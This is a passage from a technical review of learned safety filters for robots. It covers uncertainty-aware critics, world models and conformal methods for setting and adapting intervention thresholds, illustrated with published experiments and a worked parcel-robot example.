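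On unsafe USB trajectories, the evidential critic raised its first alarm after an average of 26% of the 12-second maximum episode length, and the ensemble after 37%, a difference of about 1.3 seconds. These times are measured from the start of the episode, so they don't show how much time was left before the failure.

On the simulated block task, the evidential critic took 1 millisecond per decision and the ensemble took 7, both within the 20 milliseconds between the robot's actions. Speed was not an obstacle on the USB robot either.

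The test in which the critic became less uncertain as its data grew was also narrow. All the training and test trajectories came from one kind of failure, where the robot gets stuck between two video ports on the motherboard. Nine separately trained critics gave a consistent result, so the uncertainty estimate does respond to the amount of data about a known failure, but the test didn't include a new kind of failure.

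### Unsafe events while the robot learns

The stronger evidence for the uncertainty trigger comes from robots that learned with the filter on. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events, such as excessive force or a dropped block, throughout training. They ran each method five times in simulation and in three sessions of three hours each on the real robot. The three filtered versions below share one recovery policy.

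| Task | No filter | Single risk estimate | Evidential, risk only | Evidential, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | 270 | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Placing a nut | 450 | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 56 | 35 | 32 | 15 |

On the USB task, the number of events fell by 41 between the first column and the last. An ordinary critic with a recovery policy accounted for 21 of these. Switching to an evidential critic without using its uncertainty removed another three, and adding the uncertainty trigger removed the other 17. In simulation, the evidential critic was slightly worse than the ordinary one until the uncertainty trigger was added. The gains came mainly from the recovery policy and the uncertainty trigger, with little from the evidential risk estimate by itself.

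A separate USB test isolates the effect of the uncertainty trigger better than the prediction scores do, because it kept the policy, critic, thresholds and recovery mechanism fixed. Adding the trigger cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the robot had to back away from an unwanted contact, and from 33 to 15 when it had to free itself after getting stuck. The success rate rose from 64% to 82% in the first case and 83% in the second. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the differences are several times the spread between runs.

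Uncertainty alone was a poor trigger, since it can miss familiar dangers. Across the three tasks, the combined trigger had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Those percentages imply about 479 events for the combined trigger, 626 for risk and 695 for uncertainty. Far more of these events came from the simulated tasks than from the real robot, so the totals mostly reflect simulation.

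The moved cameras, extra objects and rearranged cables appeared only in the prediction tests, not in these training runs. The drop from 35 to 15 events therefore shows that the filter can cope with a policy that changes as it learns, in an otherwise familiar setting. It is unknown how many accidents the filter would prevent among unfamiliar cables.

### Treating unfamiliar ground as a failure

A trigger of this kind reacts when the proposed action is already questionable. By then, the robot may be moving too fast to stop before it enters an unfamiliar area. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, count unfamiliar situations as failures when they train the critic, so that the filter can intervene earlier.

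Their system learns a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. The critic and its fallback policy then train on trajectories that the model generates. This avoids real accidents, but the model can predict impossible events. In one example, the researchers trained the model on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden zone. When the car entered the zone in a generated trajectory, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe spot elsewhere in a single step. A critic trained on such predictions learns to treat the zone as harmless.

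The imagined result looks perfectly familiar, so checking the predicted state would reveal nothing. Seo and colleagues instead check the step that led to it. Several small networks predict the next state, each giving an average and a spread, and the uncertainty u is:

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction removes the aleatoric part, which is the randomness in the outcome itself, so if five networks give the same wide prediction, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If the networks give five equally wide predictions that don't overlap, u reaches its maximum, the logarithm of 5, or about 1.6.

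The safety margin that the critic learns from then becomes:

margin = min{ known margin, κ × (ε − u) }

Here ε is the uncertainty limit and κ is a scaling constant. Suppose the parcel robot is 0.6 metres from the ledge, κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 0.8. The known margin is 0.6, but the second term is −0.3, so the step counts as a failure. The reachability equation extends this failure to earlier states. If the robot can no longer stop before the unfamiliar patch, its current state also gets a negative value, and the fallback takes over while there is still room. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out familiar trajectories, which limits how often familiar steps count as unfamiliar.

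### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

Seo and colleagues used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, so its true safe states can be computed on a grid. They trained the car's filter on 1,000 trajectories that never entered the forbidden area, so every failure lay outside the data. They then compared several measures of unfamiliarity.

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Unsafe states missed | False alarms on safe states | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
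|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with noise removed | 4.9% | 6.9% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Plain disagreement | 2.8% | 11.2% | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 0.93 | 76.9% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 21.5% | 0.83 | 79.0% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 0.78 | 64.0% |

The second and third rows have the same balanced accuracy, but the car stayed safe in 94% of runs with the second measure and 77% with the third. The third measure missed over four times as many unsafe states, but its few false alarms offset those misses in the balanced accuracy. Missed unsafe states don't fully explain the differences in safety, though. The measure in the first row missed slightly more than plain disagreement did and still kept the car safer, perhaps because it led to a better fallback policy. The last row confirms that considering only the predicted state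 is a mistake.

The results also depended heavily on the limit ε. Raising it by 0.3 made the critic miss more than half of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 doubled the false alarm rate to about 15%.

In a second experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 expert trajectories and varied the number of random ones, some of which failed by hitting the obstacle. With 10 random trajectories, the balanced accuracy was 0.93 for the uncertainty-aware filter and 0.79 for a filter that used only the recorded failures. With 500 or more, both scored 0.97. Uncertainty estimates are most useful when the data contain few failures, and more failure data can make them unnecessary.

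With 50 random trajectories, the two filters looked similarly safe on average, keeping the car safe from 97% and 98% of about 10,000 starting positions. But in 181 hard cases where the car started out pointing at the obstacle, the uncertainty-aware filter kept it safe 82% of the time and the other filter 63%.

The car tests suit this method because most unfamiliar places in them are dangerous. The exception was the area outside the map, which was safe but missing from the data, so the researchers had to use the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A real robot doesn't have this information, so the parcel robot would not enter its new, empty storeroom.

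### Blocks and a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues next used their own version of the task of pulling a block from a stack, with camera images as input. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
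| Known failures and plain disagreement | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Known failures and disagreement with noise removed | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Removing the noise from the disagreement barely affected safety, but it mattered a lot for completing the task. Plain disagreement seems to have stopped the arm because contact between blocks is partly random.

A filter that ignores uncertainty can lead to more failures than having no filter. When the arm followed a policy copied from 200 safe demonstrations, it failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with the known-failures filter. The fallback policy had also been trained on imagined trajectories, so it probably tended to choose actions that the model wrongly predicted were safe. With the uncertainty-aware filter, the arm failed in 15% of runs, although 28% timed out.

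The hardware test used the game of Jenga, where a player pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. The training data held 720 trajectories, of which 90 were failures. When a person steered the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the movements were erratic. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with the uncertainty-aware filter and in 82% with the known-failures filter.

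This is a large difference, but replays make a filter look good because the recorded actions can't respond to what it does. Once the filter changes a few movements, the rest of the sequence may miss the block altogether. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened in 19% of the steps and the other in 8%. The replays also couldn't show whether the arm would still have finished the task. The tower always had the same arrangement, with only small variations in the blocks' positions.

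For larger changes, Seo and colleagues added a rule that stops the robot when even the fallback action is too uncertain. In their examples, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour, and the robot halted when the scene looked very different. They don't report how often either outcome occurred. The filter otherwise assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state, with no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions.

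### Taking the highest of several estimates

A method can also account for uncertainty without a separate limit, by acting on the most pessimistic critic. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this for agents that adapt after training by reading the record of their earlier episodes, while their weights stay frozen. Four critics predict the future cost of each candidate action, and a shield compares the highest prediction with the remaining cost budget. The shield leaves an action's probability unchanged if that prediction fits the budget, but if it exceeds the budget by 2, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14, so the agent rarely picks it but still can.

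In three of the five test environments, the goals and obstacles moved from the centre of the map to its edges after training. In the simplest, a grid called SafeDarkRoom, the agent can't see the obstacles and has to remember where it incurred costs. There, the shield raised the average reward over 50 episodes from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In the other two, which use simulated robots called Point and Car, the shield raised costs for the first two or three episodes and lowered them after that.

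A further test on the grid varied the number of critics:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| One critic | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| Two critics | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| Four critics | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With only one critic, the method still achieved more than half of the reduction in cost. Disagreement between critics can't explain this part, so it must come from the budget check and the extra training of the shared network. Going from one critic to two raised the cost slightly, so it is hard to attribute the rest of the reduction to disagreement with much confidence.

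Taking the highest of the critics' estimates doesn't reliably produce a cautious critic. A cautious critic should rate an action at no less than its immediate cost plus the lowest estimate available at the next step. The highest estimate met this condition more often than the critics' average in three environments (in Car, at 90% of steps rather than 79%) and less often in the other two. Taking the maximum raises the estimate for the next step as well as the current one, so the critic can still fail the condition.

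The shield was over-cautious for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. It cut safety costs by 81% but reduced reward by 39%. At about a fifth of decisions, none of the eight candidate actions fitted the budget, and sampling 16 candidates didn't help. This environment also had the largest errors in predicting the next state.

### Penalising disagreement during training

Hou and colleagues have the most evidence in the set, with 175 runs covering seven methods on five tasks, five runs each. Their finished robot runs without critics. They compared the methods on average reward and on the cost in the worst of 20 test episodes. In 30 comparisons with other methods, theirs was better on both measures in 13, and better on one but worse on the other in the remaining 17. Once they allowed for variation between runs, the differences were clear on both measures in only three comparisons.

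The disagreement penalty may have contributed little to this. Hou and colleagues compared the method with and without the penalty in shorter runs on three tasks. With the penalty, reward was higher on one task, worst-case cost was lower on another, and both improved on the third but varied widely between runs. The costs were also artificial, combining a small term for large actions with a spike when the sensor readings exceeded a fixed size, which doesn't correspond to a physical hazard.

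Seo and colleagues compared penalties and filters more directly. They trained a policy for the block task with a penalty on the world model's uncertainty, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding their filter to the same policy reduced failures to 26%, although a third of the runs then timed out. On blocks with different sizes, weights and friction, the filter reduced failures from 95% to 36%. A filter can block an action even when the reward for it would outweigh a penalty.

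### Uncertainty or just more caution

A filter that intervenes more often may prevent accidents even if its uncertainty estimate does not identify where the critic is unreliable. Kahn and colleagues checked for this in 2017 by replacing the uncertainty estimate with a constant, but the newer studies lack an equally direct control. Shithil and Liu did not compare their combined trigger with a risk-only trigger that intervened equally often. In Seo and colleagues' block task, the uncertainty-aware filter took over in 38% of steps and the known-failures filter in 7%.

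Two results suggest that caution isn't the whole explanation. On the USB task, the success rate rose as unsafe events fell, whereas an over-cautious robot would usually succeed less often. One of the filters that Seo and colleagues tested learned from a conservative loss instead of an uncertainty estimate. It took over in 55% of the steps, more than any other filter, yet the arm failed as often as it did without a filter. Frequent intervention didn't help when it came at the wrong moments or used the wrong fallback actions.

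Ju and colleagues train an ensemble of their fixed-horizon classifiers, act on the most pessimistic predictions, and adjust the filter's strength according to how much the classifiers disagree. In simulations of a four-legged robot, they report fewer catastrophic failures under noisy motor commands, pushes and changed terrain than with a standard learner trained on randomised simulations, or with a safety layer that looks one step ahead. Their method differs from both of these in its horizon, filter and training loss as well as its use of an ensemble, which makes the source of the gain harder to identify. They also found that a longer horizon catches more delayed failures but is harder to learn and can make the critic over-cautious under shift.

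### How far the conditions changed

Most of these experiments changed what the robot saw or where objects stood. Few changed how the world responds to an action, as a wet floor would. The exceptions are the pushes and terrain in Ju and colleagues' tests, and the blocks with different weights and friction. Those blocks may have made the task harder more than they made it unfamiliar, because the world model's prediction error without a filter was lower on them than on the normal blocks. Hou and colleagues tested their policies on the same tasks they had trained on. In the latent Q-barrier study, the only changes in two of the five environments were new target speeds within the training range.

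That study also found an unintended shift. The Point and Car agents had trained on histories about 20 episodes long, and a longer test ran them for 100. The environment, the weights and the length of history the agent could read all stayed the same. Performance declined for both agents despite four critics and a pessimistic rule. For Point, the cost per episode rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, and the reward fell by almost half. For Car, the reward had dropped from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50.

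## Setting the intervention threshold from calibration data

The filters in these tests step in when the critic's output crosses a limit. A limit of 0.1 rarely corresponds to a 10% chance of failure when the critic is a neural network. Discounting and minimising cost push the output down, oversampled failures and a pessimistic loss push it up, and a reachability value isn't a probability at all. An engineer has to use recorded runs to find out how the critic's output relates to the actual failure rate.

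### Predicted risk and observed frequency

A critic is *calibrated* if violations occur as often as its ratings predict. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines calibration similarly for success in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot should succeed in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence.

To check this, the engineer runs the robot with the filter off, preferably in a simulator, and groups the ratings by size. With the filter on, the recorded outcome would often result from a replacement action instead of the rated one. Suppose 400 of the parcel robot's approaches to the ledge had ratings averaging 0.10, and 88 of them ended in a fall. The observed frequency is 22%, more than twice the predicted risk of 10%.

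Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, show this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a prediction F and the outcome Y, which here is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

E[(F − Y)²] = E[(F − η)²] + E[η × (1 − η)]

Here η is the actual frequency of violations among cases where the critic predicts F. The first term is the calibration error. The second is large when the critic gives the same prediction for runs that end differently. If 5% of all runs end in a violation, a critic that always outputs 0.05 has no calibration error, but it can't distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones, and with a threshold of 0.1 it never intervenes.

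Platt scaling is a simple correction that converts the critic's output to log-odds z and replaces z with a × z + b, choosing a and b to fit held-out runs. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.05, an output of 0.10 becomes 0.22, which matches the ledge data. As long as a is positive, the outputs keep their order, so they become better calibrated but the critic gets no better at separating safe from unsafe.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also prove that the undiscounted value function achieves the best possible Brier score during an episode. Training a critic with the Bellman equation and γ = 1 therefore pushes it toward calibrated predictions, although its errors can keep it from reaching them. They tested this on networks that predict whether a robot arm will succeed, using the next step's prediction as the training target instead of the final outcome. For one type of network, the change improved the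 Brier score on unfamiliar tasks in five of six comparisons. One of those five used a real arm, and half of the recorded runs had failed, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would score 0.25. The network scored 0.288 when trained on final outcomes, worse than the constant, and 0.215 when trained on next-step predictions.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a limit without asking what the critic's output means. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

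1. Hold out n trajectories that played no part in training the critic.
2. Give each one a score, a single number that is higher when the critic did worse.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at rank ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ as the limit, where α is the error rate the engineer will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The score of a new trajectory then stays at or below the limit with probability at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the critic's accuracy, because the proof assumes only that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. It therefore falls at or below rank k with probability k/(n + 1), or more if there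 are ties.

Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment, with starting positions drawn in the same way, are exchangeable. Runs on a dry floor are generally not exchangeable with runs on a wet one, so the guarantee for one doesn't apply to the other.

### Fifty failures

An engineer who wants to limit misses calibrates only on failures, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Suppose the parcel robot has 50 held-out runs that ended in a fall with the filter off. The score for each run should be 1 minus the critic's highest risk rating while the robot still had time to stop before the fall. If later ratings counted, a critic that jumps to 0.99 when the robot is already tipping over would score well even though its alarms came too late to help.

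With α at 0.1, the formula gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to a rank of 46. The 46th-lowest score belongs to the run with the fifth-lowest peak risk. If the lowest peaks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.11, the threshold is 0.07, and the filter intervenes at any rating of 0.07 or more. It would have flagged 46 of the 50 runs, and it flags a new failure of the same kind with probability at least 46/51, or 90.2%.

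With α at 0.01, the formula gives 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to rank 51, but there are only 50 scores. The only fixed threshold that guarantees a 1% miss rate is then one that always triggers an intervention. A useful threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 failures, which is 9 for a 10% miss rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With exactly that many, the threshold is the lowest peak risk among the failures, so a single unusual run can lower it. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5 times the minimum is enough in practice, or roughly 30 failures for 5%.

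Randomising the alarms doesn't remove this limit. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning system relying only on the ranking of the scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1) × α. For 50 failures and a 1% miss rate, the minimum is 49%.

The miss rate is a share of the failures, not of all runs. If the unfiltered robot falls once in 1,000 runs and the fallback prevents every fall that the critic flags, a 10% miss rate leaves one fall in 10,000 runs.

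### A valid guarantee for a useless critic

The procedure limits misses but not false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this in simulated grasping, where a network predicted whether a gripper would pick up an object. With α at 0.05, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate still met its target, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95%. With random predictions, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the failed grasps also flags about 95% of the successful ones.

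*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates the threshold on successful runs, which bounds the chance of any false alarm during a successful run but not the chance of a miss. An engineer who has both successful and failed runs can compute the highest threshold that meets the miss target and the lowest one that meets the false alarm target. If the second is higher than the first, no single threshold meets both targets, and the critic itself has to improve.

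### Pouring from an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set a threshold this way on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. A camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle contains rice. A touch sensor in the gripper provides some evidence about the bottle's contents.

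The researchers trained two world models on 650 recorded movements, half of them with an empty bottle. One model received only camera images, and the other also received touch data. Each predicted the result of the next 16 actions, and the arm stopped if the highest predicted chance of a spill reached the threshold.

The researchers first tilted a full bottle 50 times with the filter off. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2. The model with touch did so only once. The researchers then used these 50 spills as the calibration set, with α at 0.12. The formula gives rank 45, which corresponds to the sixth-lowest predicted probability. They then tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

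| Inputs | Threshold | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 is close to the 12% target, so the calibration worked equally well for both models. But the camera-only filter was nearly useless. It did little better than random ratings, which would have let through about 12% of the pours whether or not the bottle was full. Even the filter with touch blocked 40% of the harmless pours.

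A calibrated threshold also can't make up for a bad fallback. In the study's other task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. The fallback trained on ordinary camera images left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 runs, while the one that also had thermal images lifted it every time.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% in the parcel robot's guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. The threshold comes from one of those sets, so that threshold's detection rate can be higher or lower than 90%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, if the cases are independent and there are no ties, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) × α rounded down.

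With 50 failures and α at 0.1, the detection rate has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about four percentage points. There is a 43% chance that the threshold misses more than a tenth of future failures, and a 5% chance that it misses more than about 17%. With 1,000 failures, the detection rate typically lies between 88% and 92%. An engineer who has only 50 failures and wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than a tenth can use the second-lowest peak risk instead of the fifth-lowest. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.07 to 0.02, which causes more false alarms.

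The guarantee also averages over kinds of failure. If one fall in ten happens while the robot is turning, a threshold that misses all of those falls but catches all the others still catches 90%. Calibrating separately for each kind of fall makes the guarantee hold for each kind, but with α at 0.1 this requires at least nine failures of each kind.

The guarantee also does not prevent misses from occurring together. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. For example, a hundred parcel robots with the same critic could all miss the same loose panel in one day.

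### One step or a whole episode

Because each of the 50 runs has one score, the parcel robot's guarantee covers a whole run. If the engineer calibrates single steps instead, each step has a chance α of an error. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the chance of any violation along a path is at most the sum of the error rates at its steps. For 500 steps with α = 0.01, this bound is 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The true chance of at least one error could be 1% if errors at all steps occur in the same runs, or above 99% if they are independent.

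Keeping the sum of the per-step error rates to 0.1 over 500 steps requires an α of 0.0002 and at least 4,999 calibration cases. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a filter that adds a safety margin based on held-out prediction errors. With 1,000 steps, two constraints and a total target of 2%, each check can fail at most once in 100,000 times, but a calibration set of 2,000 cases can't support a rate below about one in 2,000.

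Feldman and colleagues calibrate on a single state per failure, the one where a human observer stopped the run as unsafe. Every unsafe run has exactly one such state, so flagging that state flags the run. Counting every step of a run as a separate case doesn't help, because neighbouring steps are too similar to be independent.

Scoring a whole run has a drawback too, since a long safe run has many chances for a false alarm. If each safe step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of 500-step runs contain at least one. Seo and colleagues therefore let a small share of the steps in each familiar run exceed their uncertainty limit, and calibrate so that most runs stay within that share.

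### Correcting reachability values

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, used both kinds of guarantee, one for single states and one for whole trajectories. Their simulated car had to overtake one vehicle while another approached from the opposite direction. Under the basic controller, which ignored both vehicles, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. The researchers trained five reachability critics that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own fallback policy.

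A reachability critic is dangerous when it predicts a larger safety margin than its fallback can deliver. To measure this, Tabbara and colleagues took one state from each of 10,000 trajectories, ran the fallback from there and computed the value V* that it actually achieved. The score is the amount by which the critic's value V was too high:

score = max(0, V − V*)

The filter uses the conformal limit q on these scores to correct the critic's value V. The fallback takes over when V − q for the predicted next state is zero or less, so the filter intervenes earlier for critics that overestimate safety more. The table shows the results for α = 0.06 and 50 runs per filter. The road is 20 units wide, in the same units as the corrections.

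| Filter | Correction q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing a fallback at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping one fallback until the danger passes | – | 6% |

The critics rank in the same order in both columns. A large correction is therefore a warning sign about the critic before the filter goes into use, though five critics with a few violations each are thin evidence. The extra caution didn't make up for the critic's errors, since critic 2 had the widest safety margin and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its large correction activated the fallback far from any hazard, in states that were rare in the fallback's training. Lowering α didn't steadily reduce violations either, perhaps for the same reason or because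 50 runs are too few to show a trend. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that changing the switching rule changes which states the car visits, so the visited states may not be exchangeable with the calibration states.

The ensemble lets the basic controller continue if any of the five corrected values is positive. Otherwise it uses the fallback of the critic with the highest value. Tabbara and colleagues say the ensemble matched the best single critic, although it had two violations and that critic had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ensemble did better than the five critics' average of 8%, which helps an engineer who doesn't know which critic is weak. But the 94% guarantee applies to each corrected value separately, and the ensemble acts on the highest of the five. The chance that at least one is too high could be as much as 30%.

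Even for a single critic, an engineer can infer almost nothing about an episode of up to 200 steps from a 6% error rate per state. Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they run the finished system from N new starting positions and count the k runs that end in a violation. By their formula, the probability that another run stays safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which gives 48/51, or about 94%. But with so few runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. Because the second stage tests whole trajectories of the finished system, it doesn't depend on the first stage's calibration states matching those the car later visits. The engineer has to repeat it after any change to the threshold, the controller or the fallback.

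## Keeping the threshold valid when conditions change

A conformal guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the calibration cases. An engineer can recalibrate after changing the controller or the fallback, but floors, loads and the people around a robot also change, often without warning.

### How quickly the guarantee decays

The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The threshold catching a failure is one such event, so if the score distribution shifts by d, the detection rate can fall by at most d. For example, if d is 0.2, a 90% guarantee can fall as low as 70%.

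Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the parcel robot's falls and misses the 10% that happen while the robot is turning. If a new layout with more corners raises the share of turning falls to 30%, the old and new distributions of falls differ by 0.2 and the detection rate drops to 70%. This is the worst case for a shift of that size, because all the extra falls are the kind the critic misses.

Feldman and colleagues give a theorem for this loss. With N calibration failures and a target miss rate α:

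detection rate ≥ 1 − α − N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

With N = 50, α = 0.1 and d = 0.2, this bound guarantees only 55%. The paper prints the inequality backwards, but the proof gives a lower bound. Because the new failure is independent of the recorded ones, the simpler argument also applies to the paper's method and gives a stronger guarantee of 70%.

They tested the effect on a simulated quadcopter that sometimes hit pillars at either end of a room. They calibrated a warning system on 25 crashes, with a target miss rate of 5%, and then changed how often the quadcopter started at each end. The miss rate stayed near 5% if the 25 crashes came from both ends, even in a ratio of one to three. But if they all came from one end, the miss rate rose steeply, almost as fast as the theorem allows, as crashes at the other end became more common.

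Only changes in the failures affect the guarantee. If the quadcopter starts farther from the pillars but still hits them in the same way, the guarantee holds even though the flights look different.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If the mix of cases has changed, the engineer can use importance weighting, which weights each calibration case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

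The threshold is then the highest one for which:

weight of missed failures + weight of the new case ≤ α × total weight

The total includes the new case. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

In the new layout, a turning fall has a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and any other fall has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Suppose the robot's 50 recorded falls include five turning falls, which have the five lowest peak risks. For α = 0.1, weighting lowers the threshold from 0.07 to 0.01 while the robot is turning and to 0.02 otherwise. It also reduces the effective sample size from 50 to about 35.

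The method assumes that the critic still scores each kind of failure the same way and that only the frequencies have changed. A wet floor breaks this assumption, because the same approach to the ledge can now end differently. The engineer also has to estimate the ratio from data gathered under the new conditions, and any error in that estimate affects the threshold. As with a changed policy, weighting can't help if the old data contain no turning falls.

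### Enlarging the margin

Engineers who can bound how much the distribution will change can calibrate for a stricter target, even if they don't know how it will change. If d is at most 0.05, calibrating with α − d = 0.05 instead of 0.1 keeps the miss rate within 10% after the shift. For the 50 falls above, the threshold drops from 0.07 to 0.02.

The number of recorded failures needed rises quickly with d, because a larger d requires a stricter target. At d = 0.09, the minimum is 99. Once d reaches 0.1, only a filter that always intervenes meets the target. The bound on d is also hard to justify, since it compares known data with conditions the robot hasn't met yet.

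*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes such a margin for a simulated F-16 fighter. A learned controller sets the throttle, and the airspeed must stay within a band during the last seconds of the flight. This requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. A shield predicts the next airspeeds, adds a conformal margin for prediction error, and looks for a throttle setting that meets the requirement even in the worst case.

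The hardest test changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, moved the target speed in mid-flight and narrowed the band. The controller met the requirement in 12 of 20 flights without a shield, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes and 19 with the conformal shield. The difference between 15 and 19 could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't test the enlarged margin, because the paper makes that step optional and reports no bound on the shift.

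### Adapting after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs neither a probability ratio nor a bound on the shift. After every step, the program checks whether the last prediction error exceeded the margin and updates α:

new α = old α + λ × (target − error)

Here error is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a learning rate. With a target of 0.1 and λ at 0.05, each error lowers α by 0.045, which widens the margin, and each correct step raises it by 0.005. Whatever the data, the share of errors over T steps exceeds the target by at most:

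(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value. If that is 0.1, the excess is at most 19/T, or about 0.04 over 500 steps.

This guarantee applies only to an average over time. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, apply the update while a robot learns its own dynamics. They state a theorem that the safety constraint holds with probability 1 − α at each step, but the update can't guarantee that for individual steps.

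The method also depends on timely feedback. A robot that predicts its position a tenth of a second ahead can check the prediction a tenth of a second later. If the critic predicts a fall 20 steps ahead, the robot takes 20 more actions before the first error can change the margin.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the fallback must be "eventually safe", meaning that if the margin stays wide for long enough, the error rate drops below the target. Slowing down usually has this effect because nearby hazards become easier to predict, but it may not on a wet floor if braking makes the robot slide.

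A test in simulated highway traffic used a car that switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when the predicted danger plus the adaptive margin was too high. Training used speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. With the upper limit raised to 50, the fast policy drove for an average of 13 seconds before crashing or reaching the 40-second limit, and the switching car drove for 35. Much of this difference comes from speed, since the switching car averaged 25 metres per second and the fast policy 36. A policy that received the margin as an extra input and learned how to use it lasted only 20 seconds.

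### ACoFi

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the adaptive update to a reachability critic. Its method, ACoFi, selects either the task policy or a learned safe policy to control the robot at each step.

After each action, ACoFi uses the next state to compute what the critic's rating should have been, following the discounted reachability equation. The score is the amount by which the original rating was too optimistic, or zero if it wasn't. ACoFi keeps all past scores, and the current α determines which quantile q of them serves as the margin. The task policy stays in control only if:

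rating of its action ≥ q + γ × ε + (1 − γ) × l

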